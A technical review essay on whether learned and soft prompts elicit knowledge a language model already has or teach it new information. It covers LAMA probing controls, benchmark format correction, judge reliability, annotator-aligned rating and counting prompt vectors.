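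Prompts can outperform fine-tuning on small datasets. Shin and colleagues repeated their experiments with 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples. Fine-tuning remained better for sentiment, but on the balanced inference test their trigger tokens matched fine-tuned BERT and clearly beat fine-tuned RoBERTa, which sometimes failed to learn at all. The best evidence that gradients help with problems that require written reasoning comes from GReaTer's results with 50 training examples per task, at least for open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

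Rewriting is the natural option when a company offers its model only through an interface that returns text. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on five BBH tasks from 61.6 to 69.6 without access to either model's weights. Their toolkit uses gradient search for small open models and written feedback for large ones. These comparisons don't show whether gradients would find better prompts for the strongest models, because the largest model with a gradient-trained prompt had 14 billion parameters.

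## Control experiments on whether learned prompts reveal knowledge or add it

LAMA scores from learned prompts are a lower bound on a model's knowledge only if the facts used to train the prompts contain no information about the test facts. Control experiments have measured how much information the training facts contain about the test facts, and how much learned prompts benefit from it.

### How BERT's score on LAMA rose

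Each fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. The main set comes from Wikidata, a public database, and has 34,039 facts about 41 relations. Each relation has its own prompt. BERT gets a fact right if the object is its most probable word for the blank in the prompt.

The table shows results from *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021), averaged over relations. In one-to-one relations, each subject has its own object, as with capitals. In many-to-one relations, such as place of birth, many subjects share an object. In many-to-many relations, such as shared borders, a subject can also have several objects.

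| Prompt | All relations | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% |
| Hand-written or paraphrased | 34.1% | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% |
| AutoPrompt, 5 trigger tokens | 42.2% | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% |
| OptiPrompt, best version | 48.6% | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% |

For the second row, Jiang and colleagues chose the best prompt for each relation from the hand-written ones and their paraphrases. Their combinations of prompts scored higher. Shin and colleagues reported slightly better results for AutoPrompt, 42.9% with five tokens and 43.3% with seven, probably because they used a different vocabulary. They concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

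OptiPrompt, Zhong and colleagues' own method, trains a separate soft prompt for each relation on 800 facts that are not in LAMA, and uses 200 more as development data. In the basic version, BERT receives the subject, five trained vectors and the blank. The vectors start at random values, and this version scored 47.6%. The best version starts from LAMA's hand-written prompts. The citizenship prompt has the form "Dante is … citizen", so OptiPrompt places one vector before the blank, starting at the embedding of "is", and one after it, starting at the embedding of "citizen".

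### What the training facts give away

Zhong and colleagues first checked how many LAMA facts they could predict from the training facts alone, without BERT. Always giving a relation's most common answer was right 17.3% of the time. In some relations, one answer is far more common than the others. For example, Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents.

They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word in a subject's name occurs with each answer. For a name with the words w₁ to wₙ, it picks the answer o with the highest value of

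P(o | relation) × P(o | w₁) × … × P(o | wₙ).

The classifier learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It got 62.0% of the manufacturers right, while always guessing the most common one got 8.9%. Its average accuracy over all relations was 24.6%, only 6.5 points below BERT with hand-written prompts.

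On capitals, the classifier scored 0.3%, because capitals rarely repeat. They are also the only group in the table where learned prompts did worse than hand-written ones. The group has only two relations, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for them and that the searches missed those prompts. But the result is also consistent with learned prompts getting much of their advantage from recurring answers.

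### Prompt searches on random weights

To test whether prompts can exploit useful patterns in the training facts, Zhong and colleagues ran the same searches on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network holds no facts, so any success must come from the examples used in the search. In a second control, they kept BERT's trained layers and randomised only its embeddings, which cuts the link between each word and what BERT learned about it. They also fine-tuned both networks to see how much a method with more freedom could learn from the same facts. The figures below for the two controls are averages of their published results for the 41 relations.

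| Network | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT | 42% | 49% | – |
| Random embeddings, trained layers | 4% | 20% | 26% |
| All weights random | 0% | 17% | 21% |

With fully random weights, OptiPrompt got nearly all its correct answers by making the network give the most common answer. It got 72.3% of the continents right this way, all of them Antarctica. The clearest exception was the languages people speak. The network answered English for some people and French for others, and got 25.3% right, with only 7.3 points coming from the most common answer. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the prompt used clues in people's names or produced the two answers at random.

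OptiPrompt could exploit more patterns when only BERT's embeddings were randomised than when all its weights were. On membership of organisations, it scored 45.8% with random embeddings but 2.2% with fully random weights. The trained layers probably helped it connect words in a name with particular answers, even though the random embeddings didn't encode the words' meanings.

A larger BERT and two related models gave similar results. On a smaller test set that suited all the models, OptiPrompt scored 17 to 20% with random weights and 45 to 53% with trained ones. The difference may not all reflect knowledge, because a prompt may exploit the training facts better with a trained network. AutoPrompt, for example, scored zero on random weights, presumably because the search is harder there. Yet with its prompts for the trained BERT, the model gave the most common answer more than 95% of the time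 on six relations.

One of these relations was the position a person has held. AutoPrompt's trigger tokens included "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. This was right for 27.2% of them, compared with 8.0% for the hand-written prompt, even though the answer no longer depended on the person. Shin and colleagues' ban on proper nouns and training answers didn't prevent this, because "consecrated" suggests a bishop without naming one.

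Prompts in plain English can have the same problem if researchers select them by their accuracy on training facts, as Jiang and colleagues did. One of their prompts for this relation just adds "a" to the end of the hand-written "has the position of". This raised BERT's share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found a similar tendency across several kinds of prompt. It compared the distribution of answers a prompt produces without a subject to the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. The closer the two distributions were, the better the prompt performed. The paper concludes that better prompts overfit the benchmark and are no better at retrieving knowledge. But the correlation has another possible explanation. A prompt that makes clear the answer should be a city would also bring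 the distributions closer, and would help the model use what it knows.

### Easy facts and hard facts

To estimate how much of the improvement came from the training facts, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the naive Bayes classifier or either of the two fine-tuned random networks predicted it correctly, which gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table shows gains over the hand-written prompts in percentage points.

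| Prompt | Easy facts | Gain | Hard facts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | – | 24.3% | – |
| Hand-written or paraphrased | 47.0% | 5.5 | 25.6% | 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7 | 26.7% | 2.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 34.1 | 33.0% | 8.7 |

AutoPrompt's advantage almost disappears on hard facts, but OptiPrompt keeps a substantial one. There are more than twice as many hard facts as easy ones. The results for individual relations imply that OptiPrompt added roughly 4,200 correct answers on easy facts and 2,000 on hard ones, so about a third of its net gain was on facts that the classifiers couldn't predict.

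Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better than earlier methods both at learning from training facts and at eliciting facts from BERT. This is good evidence against taking the random-weight results as proof that learned prompts reveal nothing. A single prompt can make common answers more likely and also help BERT retrieve uncommon ones. For example, the paraphrased prompt for where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked led BERT to answer London, the most common answer in the training facts. AutoPrompt's prompt produced Copenhagen, and OptiPrompt's produced the correct answer, Oslo.

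A correct answer to a hard question still doesn't prove that BERT knows the fact. Zhong and colleagues point out that the training facts may contain patterns that their three classifiers missed. BERT can also guess from a name, for example by predicting that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome without having learned anything about that person. On the other hand, BERT may well know many of the easy facts, since it got 41.5% of them right with hand-written prompts, which involved no training facts.

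Some of the gains on hard facts also come from fixing a badly worded prompt. The hand-written prompt for citizenship scored 0%, apparently because "is … citizen" calls for an adjective such as "Danish", while the correct answers in LAMA are country names. AutoPrompt scored 43.1% on the hard citizenship facts, which alone accounts for about two-fifths of its net gain on hard facts. The learned prompt brought out something BERT could already do, but so did the ordinary wording "is a citizen of", which scored 31.9% on the same facts without gradient search.

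### Reading a sentence or recalling a fact

Shin and colleagues used a different control for extracting a fact from a sentence. BERT received a sentence that states the fact, followed by the subject, the trigger tokens and the blank. With AutoPrompt, it answered 90.7% correctly, compared with 58.0% for an older model trained specifically for extraction. But BERT might have known many of the answers without reading the sentences.

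Shin and colleagues replaced the object in each test sentence with a random one. In a sentence about the actor Ryo Kase, for example, they changed his birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire and treated "Yorkshire" as the correct answer. They then searched for new prompts on data altered in the same way.

| Model and prompt | True sentences | Altered sentences | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
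| Extraction model | 58.0% | 58.8% | +0.9 |
| BERT, hand-written | 69.1% | 28.0% | −41.0 |
| BERT, Jiang and colleagues' prompts | 76.6% | 30.8% | −45.8 |
| BERT, AutoPrompt | 90.7% | 56.4% | −34.3 |
| RoBERTa, AutoPrompt | 60.3% | 29.0% | −31.4 |

The extraction model did as well as before, so the altered sentences were probably no harder to process. BERT's drop of 34 points shows that much of its original score came from something other than the sentence. Shin and colleagues attribute that part to BERT's background knowledge, but it could also have come from answer frequencies the prompt had picked up, because random replacement makes both less useful.

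The scores on altered sentences may be more informative than the drop. On these sentences, BERT did twice as well with AutoPrompt as with the hand-written prompts, a gain of 28 points. Neither BERT's memory nor a preference for common answers would help much with an answer chosen at random. A handful of trigger tokens also has little room to store a procedure for reading sentences. Most likely, the prompt made BERT rely more on the text it was given, which would be a clear case of elicitation.

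### Four checks for a new experiment

Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me the Facts!*, surveyed methods for testing factual knowledge. They considered it still unclear whether optimised prompts score better because they leak new knowledge into the model. They recommended accounting for both the model's pretraining text and the distribution of facts in the benchmark. Their survey and the LAMA experiments suggest four checks for anyone who wants to present a learned prompt as elicitation.

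1. **A random-weight control.** Run the same search, with the same examples and prompt length, on a network with random weights. A high score means that the examples alone can produce much of the result. A low score is less informative because the search may simply have failed, so it is worth randomising only the embeddings as well, and fine-tuning the random network.
2. **A label-frequency baseline.** Report the score for always giving the most common answer, and how often the prompted model gives that answer. It is better still to use a test in which all answers are equally common. Youssef and colleagues list a dataset of this kind, WIKI-UNI, which is otherwise similar to LAMA.
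3. **Held-out relations.** Train a prompt on some relations, such as birthplaces and employers, and test it on others, such as religions. The prompt then can't contain the frequencies of religions. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt train a separate prompt for each relation, so this check needs a different design, such as one soft prompt in front of many ordinary questions.
4. **Limited capacity.** Find the shortest prompt that works, and compare the amount of information it could store with the amount needed to answer the test questions.

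The capacity limit should cover everything the experimenter trains, including any new output layer. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the input and output embeddings of randomly initialized transformers, which then achieved perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks. Training only one of the two embeddings was generally not enough. A soft prompt has far fewer trainable parameters, but the result shows that a network can learn a task even if all the layers between the embeddings keep their random weights.

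### Evidence from newer generative models

Few researchers have applied these controls to learned prompts for modern generative models. The LAMA results come only from BERT and its relatives. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) included a random-weight control for a left-to-right model, but only for the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Most of the relevant recent work measures how much a soft prompt can store, or studies fine-tuning instead of prompts.

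The capacity measurements give good reason for caution. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a particular text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. The model can predict some of an English text without help, so they also tested random words, and the limit fell to 792 tokens. They also tested fan fiction published after the model's release, to rule out memorised text.

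They then measured how much information the vector supplied by comparing the text's total cross-entropy with and without it. The vector supplied about 4,900 bits for old books, 4,800 for the new fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. A single trained vector can therefore give this model about 4,500 bits of information it never had. This is 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits (4,096 numbers at 16 bits each), but far more than the 78 bits in five trigger tokens. If each answer on a test were one of 1,000 equally common options, it would take about 10 bits, so one vector could in principle store more than 400 answers. The real number is probably lower, because finding the right answer for each question is harder than reproducing a fixed text.

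Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that trained vectors can make a model produce text it has never seen about as easily as text from its training. So getting a particular output with a soft prompt is no evidence that the model had learned it. Tests on new questions are much more informative, provided that the training examples don't give away the answers.

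*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a narrower control on a current model for images and text. With the soft prompt in place, the model describes the objects it is looking for, and the researchers turn its descriptions into a written instruction. They give this instruction to the model without the soft prompt. They then repeat the procedure with descriptions that the model wrote without the soft prompt. The difference in scores shows what the soft prompt added, but this could still have come from the training images.

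Another approach is to measure how much a model learns from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for fine-tuning. The model goes through n examples one at a time, and the experimenter records the loss on each before using it for training. The excess description length (EDL) is the sum of these losses minus n times the final model's average loss on new examples:

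EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights just before example i, and θ* for the final weights. Suppose the losses on four successive examples are 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the final model's test loss is 1 bit per example. The EDL is 7 − 4 = 3 bits. If the labels are random, nothing in them helps with new examples, so the expected EDL is zero even if the model memorises the training set.

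*Bits That Count* applies this measure to fine-tuned models and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. Sometimes a few bits from a single example are enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Even a single soft-prompt vector is large by this standard, with 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

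These papers concern fine-tuning, but researchers could calculate the EDL of a soft prompt in the same way, with the prompt's vectors in place of the weights. A low EDL alone wouldn't establish elicitation, because it takes only a few bits to specify that the answer is always "bishop". The experimenter would still need to compare the prompt's score with the label-frequency baseline.

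## Using soft prompts to separate knowledge from answer format

Random-weight controls check whether a learned prompt scores too high because the training examples gave away the answers. A score can also be too low if a model gets the right answer but the scoring software doesn't recognise it. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) train short soft prompts to correct this second error.

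In a blog post with the same title, Erkan illustrates the problem with a question from GSM8K. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. A base model correctly calculates that Leigh has 16. But the scoring software looks for a line that reads "#### 16", and the model leaves out the marker. The model then repeats the question, answers 8, and keeps repeating the question. The benchmark counts this as a failure. With a soft prompt, the model does the same calculation, ends with "#### 16" and stops.

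Post-trained models can lose points this way too. Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, tested models on 200 reasoning tasks, 167 of which required a line starting with "ANSWER:". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78.5% under the strict rules and 95.5% when Claude Opus 4.7 graded the same responses by their content.

Strict scoring can also make training look far more effective than it was. Under the strict rules, Qwen3.5-4B got none of Strozzi's 200 tasks right before fine-tuning and 83.5% afterwards. Under content grading, its score rose from 85.0% to 92.0%. Missing "ANSWER:" lines can't explain the whole difference between the two scores before fine-tuning, because Opus graded 33 of the tasks by content even under the strict rules, and the model failed those too. The 85.0% came from a separate run, so something else probably went wrong in the strictly scored run.

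### Measuring knowledge and format separately

Erkan and colleagues score each model in two ways. Knowledge accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in any format. Format-following accuracy is the share it answers in the expected format, correctly or not. "Knowledge" is a loose term here, since it includes the ability to do arithmetic.

| Measure | Multiple-choice tasks | Open-ended tasks |
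|---|---|---|
| Knowledge accuracy | The model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others | A judging model, Qwen3-32B, finds the correct answer anywhere in the response |
| Format-following accuracy | The generated text exactly matches one of the options | The same judging model finds the format correct |

An ordinary benchmark score requires both at once. If K is knowledge accuracy, F is format-following accuracy and both describe the same responses, the strict score S must lie in the range

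max(0, K + F − 1) ≤ S ≤ min(K, F).

If K is 60% and F is 10%, the strict score can't exceed 10%. If F rises to 95% and K stays the same, the strict score must be between 55% and 60%, so it becomes a good estimate of K.

To raise F, Erkan and colleagues train ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 of the benchmark's training examples, then evaluate on its test split. Training takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. Across seven models and seven datasets, format-following accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Multiple-choice tasks needed only about 40 steps, because the model only has to copy one of the options, while open-ended tasks needed about 80.

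Base models scored significantly higher with the soft prompts than with zero-shot or few-shot prompts, and their scores came closer to those of their post-trained versions. Some post-trained models also improved.

### What flat knowledge accuracy rules out

Knowledge accuracy did not rise, which suggests that the soft prompts did not teach the models many new answers. Most of the improvement in the strict scores must therefore come from the prompts making answers that the models could already produce count as correct. This is elicitation in a narrow sense, since there is no sign that the prompts brought out answers the models had previously failed to give.

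Erkan attributes the result partly to the size of the prompt, which she thinks is just large enough to learn a format but too small to acquire new knowledge. Kuratov and colleagues' capacity experiments contradict the claim that it is too small for new knowledge. They stored a text of 7,168 tokens in 16 input vectors for Llama-3.2-1B. A single vector carried about 2,100 bits of information for that model, more than the 1,280 bits needed to store the answers to 640 four-option questions. The short training and the new test questions are better safeguards than the prompt's size, since memorised training answers help little on new questions.

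More training might well have raised knowledge accuracy. Erkan and colleagues chose 80 steps because it gave the best format-following without a gain in knowledge, so they found no gain partly because of when they stopped. Roll's PolyPrompt vectors, trained on far more questions, raised multiple-choice accuracy under scoring that didn't depend on the format of generated text.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If a prompt led a model to correctly answer 50 questions it used to get wrong, but to miss 50 it used to get right, its knowledge accuracy would stay the same. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal these changes.

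On open-ended tasks, the measure may also favour the untuned model. The judge accepts a response if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, so a model that keeps answering the same question has several chances to be right. For example, an untuned model might be right 50% of the time with its first answer and reach 55% through later ones. If the tuned model gives only one answer and is right 55% of the time, knowledge accuracy stays flat even though first-answer accuracy has risen by five points. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence because they don't have this problem.

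### How far the result depends on the judge

Both open-ended measures use Qwen3-32B as a judge, which the multiple-choice measures don't need. Erkan and colleagues designed the judge's instructions using examples that people had checked.

Judging models are usually accurate when the answer is clear. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how well several models judge whether an answer is correct. With a basic prompt, they were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% on ambiguous cases, which accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. About 81% of the errors were lenient, meaning the judge accepted a wrong answer. Adding examples to the prompt made the judges less lenient but improved their accuracy on ambiguous cases by only three to five points.

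If the judge's error rate were constant, it would matter little when comparing the same model before and after tuning. But the repetitive output of an untuned base model is probably more ambiguous than a short answer after a marker. If the judge marks too many of these ambiguous outputs correct, it overstates the model's initial knowledge and could hide a small gain from tuning.

Judges can also grade by their own knowledge instead of the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with random wrong ones and gave the judge responses that matched them. The judge should have accepted every response, but Qwen-2.5-32B, an older model from the same family as Erkan and colleagues' judge, accepted only 50.3% on one set of factual questions. This is an extreme test, since most benchmark answers are correct. The problem matters mainly for questions where the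 judge's own answer is wrong.

To check Opus's grades, Strozzi had GPT-5.4 regrade 2,800 responses. The two judges agreed at least 93% of the time for every model, and none of the main findings changed direction.

Knowledge can also be measured without a judge. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items. It searches the response for the text of each item, regardless of layout, and checks the list format separately. This method is consistent and takes little compute, but it would miss "NE Patriots" if the reference answer is "New England Patriots".

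Their results also show that recalling facts can be a bigger obstacle than format. The best model without extended reasoning scored below 37% on a measure that combines content and format. Scores rose sharply when the models received the Wikipedia page containing the answer, so they could organise the facts but often couldn't recall them. A soft prompt that only corrects the format would do little for such questions.

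### Are three examples a strong baseline?

Few-shot prompting is the obvious alternative to soft prompts for teaching a format. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested strong models on mathematics problems and found that worked examples mainly align the output format and don't improve the reasoning. Even eight examples usually did no better than none. If examples mostly teach format, they should help with the problem that Erkan and colleagues describe.

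The few-shot baseline uses only three examples, while the soft prompt uses about 640. With this baseline, the base models scored surprisingly low, near zero on many datasets. One possible reason is that a base model shown several questions with answers tends to write another question after answering its own. To correct for this, evaluators can cut off the output where the next question begins. A baseline with more examples and this cut-off would be a fairer test of whether training is necessary.

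Evaluators could also keep the same prompt and improve the scoring, for example by extracting the answer from the response. Erkan considers this adequate for multiple-choice tasks but unreliable for open-ended ones, where a response may contain several answers. In the seashell example, software that took the last number in the output could easily pick the wrong one. A soft prompt avoids this problem by getting the model to give a single answer.

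### Predicting the order of models after post-training

Developers often compare several base models, such as ones pretrained on different mixtures of text, before choosing which to post-train. Post-training all of them would be expensive, so Erkan and colleagues tested whether base models' scores with soft prompts predict how the models will rank after post-training.

They compare two rankings by counting the swaps of neighbouring models needed to turn one into the other. Suppose four base models rank A, B, C, D and their post-trained versions rank B, C, A, D. Swapping A with B and then A with C produces the second order, so the distance is two. The largest distance for four models is six, which occurs when one order is the reverse of the other.

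Soft-prompt scores predicted the post-trained rankings more reliably than zero-shot or few-shot scores. In Erkan's blog post, one of these baseline rankings is about 11 adjacent swaps away from the post-trained ranking, although the post's figures are reconstructions meant to convey the general pattern. If the ranking covered all seven models, the maximum would be 21 swaps and a random order would average 10.5, so the baseline was no better than chance. Most of its scores were close to zero, and the sorting software put tied models in alphabetical order, which would explain the result.

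A nearly random ranking is easy to beat, so a stronger baseline would be to rank the untuned base models by their knowledge accuracy. If tuning leaves knowledge accuracy unchanged, this ranking should predict about as well as the soft-prompt scores. The main benefit of soft prompts would then be convenience, since developers could use ordinary scoring software without a judging model.

Another option is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) found that the perplexity of base models predicted their ranking after fine-tuning on individual benchmarks well. The average agreement was 0.78 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.78 means that the two rankings order about 11% of model pairs differently. Zhang and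 colleagues fine-tuned the models for one benchmark at a time, so perplexity may predict the results of general post-training less reliably.

Post-trained rankings are the right target for a developer choosing a base model for a product, but a questionable measure of what the base models know. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model recalled facts better than the instruction-tuned version from the same family on every relation tested. Its overall F1 score was 0.116 higher, although the two also used different interfaces, which may explain part of the difference. *The Magic Correlations* reports that rankings from pretraining survive supervised fine-tuning far more reliably in some cases than in others. A base model's soft-prompt score could therefore be a good measure of its knowledge even if it predicts its post-trained rank poorly.

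### Training every model on the same benchmark

Scores from prompts trained on a benchmark's own examples can't be compared with published zero-shot scores, but they can be compared with one another if every model gets the same training. Zhang and colleagues make this argument about fine-tuning. Companies train their models on different data, some of which resembles popular benchmarks more closely, so a weaker model can score higher because its training prepared it better for a particular test.

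Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models before and after. Before fine-tuning, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks ranked roughly 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.76, and the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders fell to about 12%. For Natural Questions, an open-ended test of factual knowledge, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

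This supports giving all models the same preparation, but doesn't show that the preparation taught only format. Zhang and colleagues went through up to 50,000 examples per benchmark five times, so their models had far more opportunity to learn the tasks than Erkan and colleagues' did.

Identical settings don't guarantee equal preparation either, because soft prompt training is less reliable for some models than for others. A lower-scoring model may just have ended up with a worse prompt. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in their fine-tuning by trying three learning rates and choosing the best version of each model on separate data. Doing the same with soft prompts would make comparisons fairer but require more training.

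Some comparisons remain impossible. Many newer benchmarks have no training split, and outsiders can't train soft prompts for closed models.

### Teaching a model to rate like human annotators

Erkan and colleagues want a soft prompt to give the model as little information as possible about the answers, whereas Janusko and colleagues aim to use soft prompts to teach a judging model the standards of a particular group of people.

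Janusko and colleagues used FairBotBench, a set of conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. Three people rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, with 5 the best score for each. The researchers trained a separate prompt for each quality on each of four frozen models, using the rounded average rating as the correct answer. They tested the prompts on 1,941 further replies.

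Adding trained vectors to a short written rubric raised agreement with the human ratings in all 12 combinations of model and quality. For Qwen3.5-0.8B on bias, Krippendorff's alpha, which is negative when agreement is worse than chance, rose from −0.76 to 0.75. Agreement was also higher than with the much longer guideline that the human annotators had received.

The untuned Qwen models gave nearly every reply the same low scores, and Llama-3.1-8B partly reversed the toxicity scale, so much of the initial disagreement had little to do with recognising toxic or biased replies. The table shows Llama's agreement with the human ratings of toxicity.

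| What Llama-3.1-8B received | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Short rubric | −0.54 |
| Short rubric, with its ratings reversed afterwards | 0.39 |
| Annotators' full guideline | 0.64 |
| Short rubric and trained vectors | 0.75 |
| Trained vectors only | 0.58 |

Reversing the scale alone moved agreement from far below chance to well above it. This is a format problem much like the missing "####", because the model could distinguish the replies but scored them in reverse. The increase from 0.64 to 0.75 is harder to explain. The vectors may have supplied standards that the guideline left out, or just made the model apply the written standards more consistently.

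For Qwen3.5-9B, the trained vectors could replace the written rubric entirely. Agreement with the annotators was 0.03 to 0.08 higher without the rubric, though Janusko and colleagues also changed how they read the answer in this test, by choosing the most probable of the five digits. With the short rubric and trained vectors, Qwen3.5-9B agreed with the annotators more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. However, the GPT models received only the short rubric. The full guideline might have helped them considerably, since it alone had raised Qwen3.5-9B's agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76.

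To check whether the prompts had merely learned which ratings are common in FairBotBench, Janusko and colleagues tested the toxicity prompts on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. Agreement improved for all four models, reaching 0.62 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B. A preference for common ratings alone can't explain this improvement, but learning which end of the scale means "toxic" could explain part of it.

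Janusko and colleagues couldn't tell whether the prompts add information or reorganise what the models already represent. A test proposed by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, would favour reorganisation. They train one constant vector per layer and add it to the model's internal state for every input. They conclude that the model already had the capacity if the vectors also work on inputs outside the training data, and that the training items were memorised if the vectors work only on those. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 74.6% with these vectors, 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models.

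However, the same method also worked for arbitrary rules that the models can't have learned in pretraining, such as a letter cipher and an invented lookup table. Gröger and colleagues explain that the model could already use a table once the vectors supplied it. Something similar may happen with human ratings. A model can learn from ordinary text to recognise a rude reply, but to match where a particular group of annotators draws the line between a 3 and a 4, it needs their guideline or their ratings.

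## Counting soft-prompt vectors to measure how accessible a capability is

Most experiments with soft prompts fix the number of vectors in advance. Erkan and colleagues used 10 to teach a format, and Janusko and colleagues used 32 to teach a rating standard. Nordby instead varies the number to measure how many trained vectors a behaviour requires. The more it requires, from one to hundreds, the further the behaviour is from what the model does without them. Evaluators could use this number to compare models, or to track whether a dangerous ability is becoming easier to elicit with each new model.

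### Conditional distance and saturation

Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of a frozen model M on task D after training a soft prompt of n vectors. Nordby defines the conditional distance as the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to a threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }.

The name reflects how left-to-right models work, since each token in the context further conditions the prediction of the next one. Training puts as much useful information as it can into each vector, so the number of vectors roughly indicates how much information the model needs to produce the behaviour.

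Many tasks have no natural threshold. For these, Nordby uses the point of saturation, the smallest n at which one more vector lowers the loss by no more than a set amount ε:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }.

The formula printed in the paper reverses the two losses. Under that formula, a prompt would count as saturated whenever adding another vector lowered the loss, because the difference would be negative.

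Suppose the loss is 5.0 without a prompt and 3.0, 1.8 and 1.7 with one, two and three vectors. For T = 2, the conditional distance is two vectors. For ε = 0.2, the loss also saturates at two vectors, because the third lowers it by only 0.1.

### Results on small models

Nordby ran nearly all the experiments on Pythia, a family of open base models, using versions with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The table shows the loss on new examples for prompts of different lengths. A loss of 2.3 means the correct token typically gets a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%.

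| Task | Model | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat one token | 70M | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Repeat nine tokens | 70M | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 |
| Skip eight tokens ahead | 410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path | 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
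| Predict chess moves | 160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The first task is a control. Pretraining had already optimised the models for predicting text from this dataset, so Nordby expected no improvement and found none. This shows that adding trained vectors doesn't automatically lower the loss. Prompts also failed to adapt the 410-million-parameter model to a different collection of web text, where the loss was 3.00 without a prompt and 2.99 with 64 vectors.

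Repeating a single token was easy for every model. One vector cut the loss from 19.1 to 1.81 in the smallest model and from 19.8 to 0.16 in the largest. This fits Lester and colleagues' finding that larger models can perform well with shorter prompts.

In the pathfinding task, the model receives an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and has to write the moves from A to B, or report that no path exists. A single vector removed most of the loss, but this took little understanding of the grid, because the answers use only six different letters and choosing among them at random would give a loss of about 1.8. With one vector, the 70-million-parameter model wrote moves in a reasonable format that had little to do with the board. With 64 vectors, the 410-million-parameter model solved one of the published examples but reported that another had no path when it did.

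Chess performance improved over the widest range of prompt lengths. In the 160-million-parameter model, the loss fell to 0.94 with 256 vectors and 0.91 with 1,024. Yet even with the longest prompt, the model struggled to produce legal moves. It often got the notation almost right, and sometimes drifted into unrelated text. Nordby concludes that the models probably have no significant hidden chess ability, and that the vectors repurpose parts of the model to improve surface features such as the format of the moves. Nordby also suggests that the models may have some ability but be unable to use it with this notation.

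### Why the count depends on the search

These experiments give only a rough estimate of the conditional distance because Nordby tried few prompt lengths. If a prompt of four vectors reaches the threshold and a prompt of one doesn't, the distance could be two, three or four.

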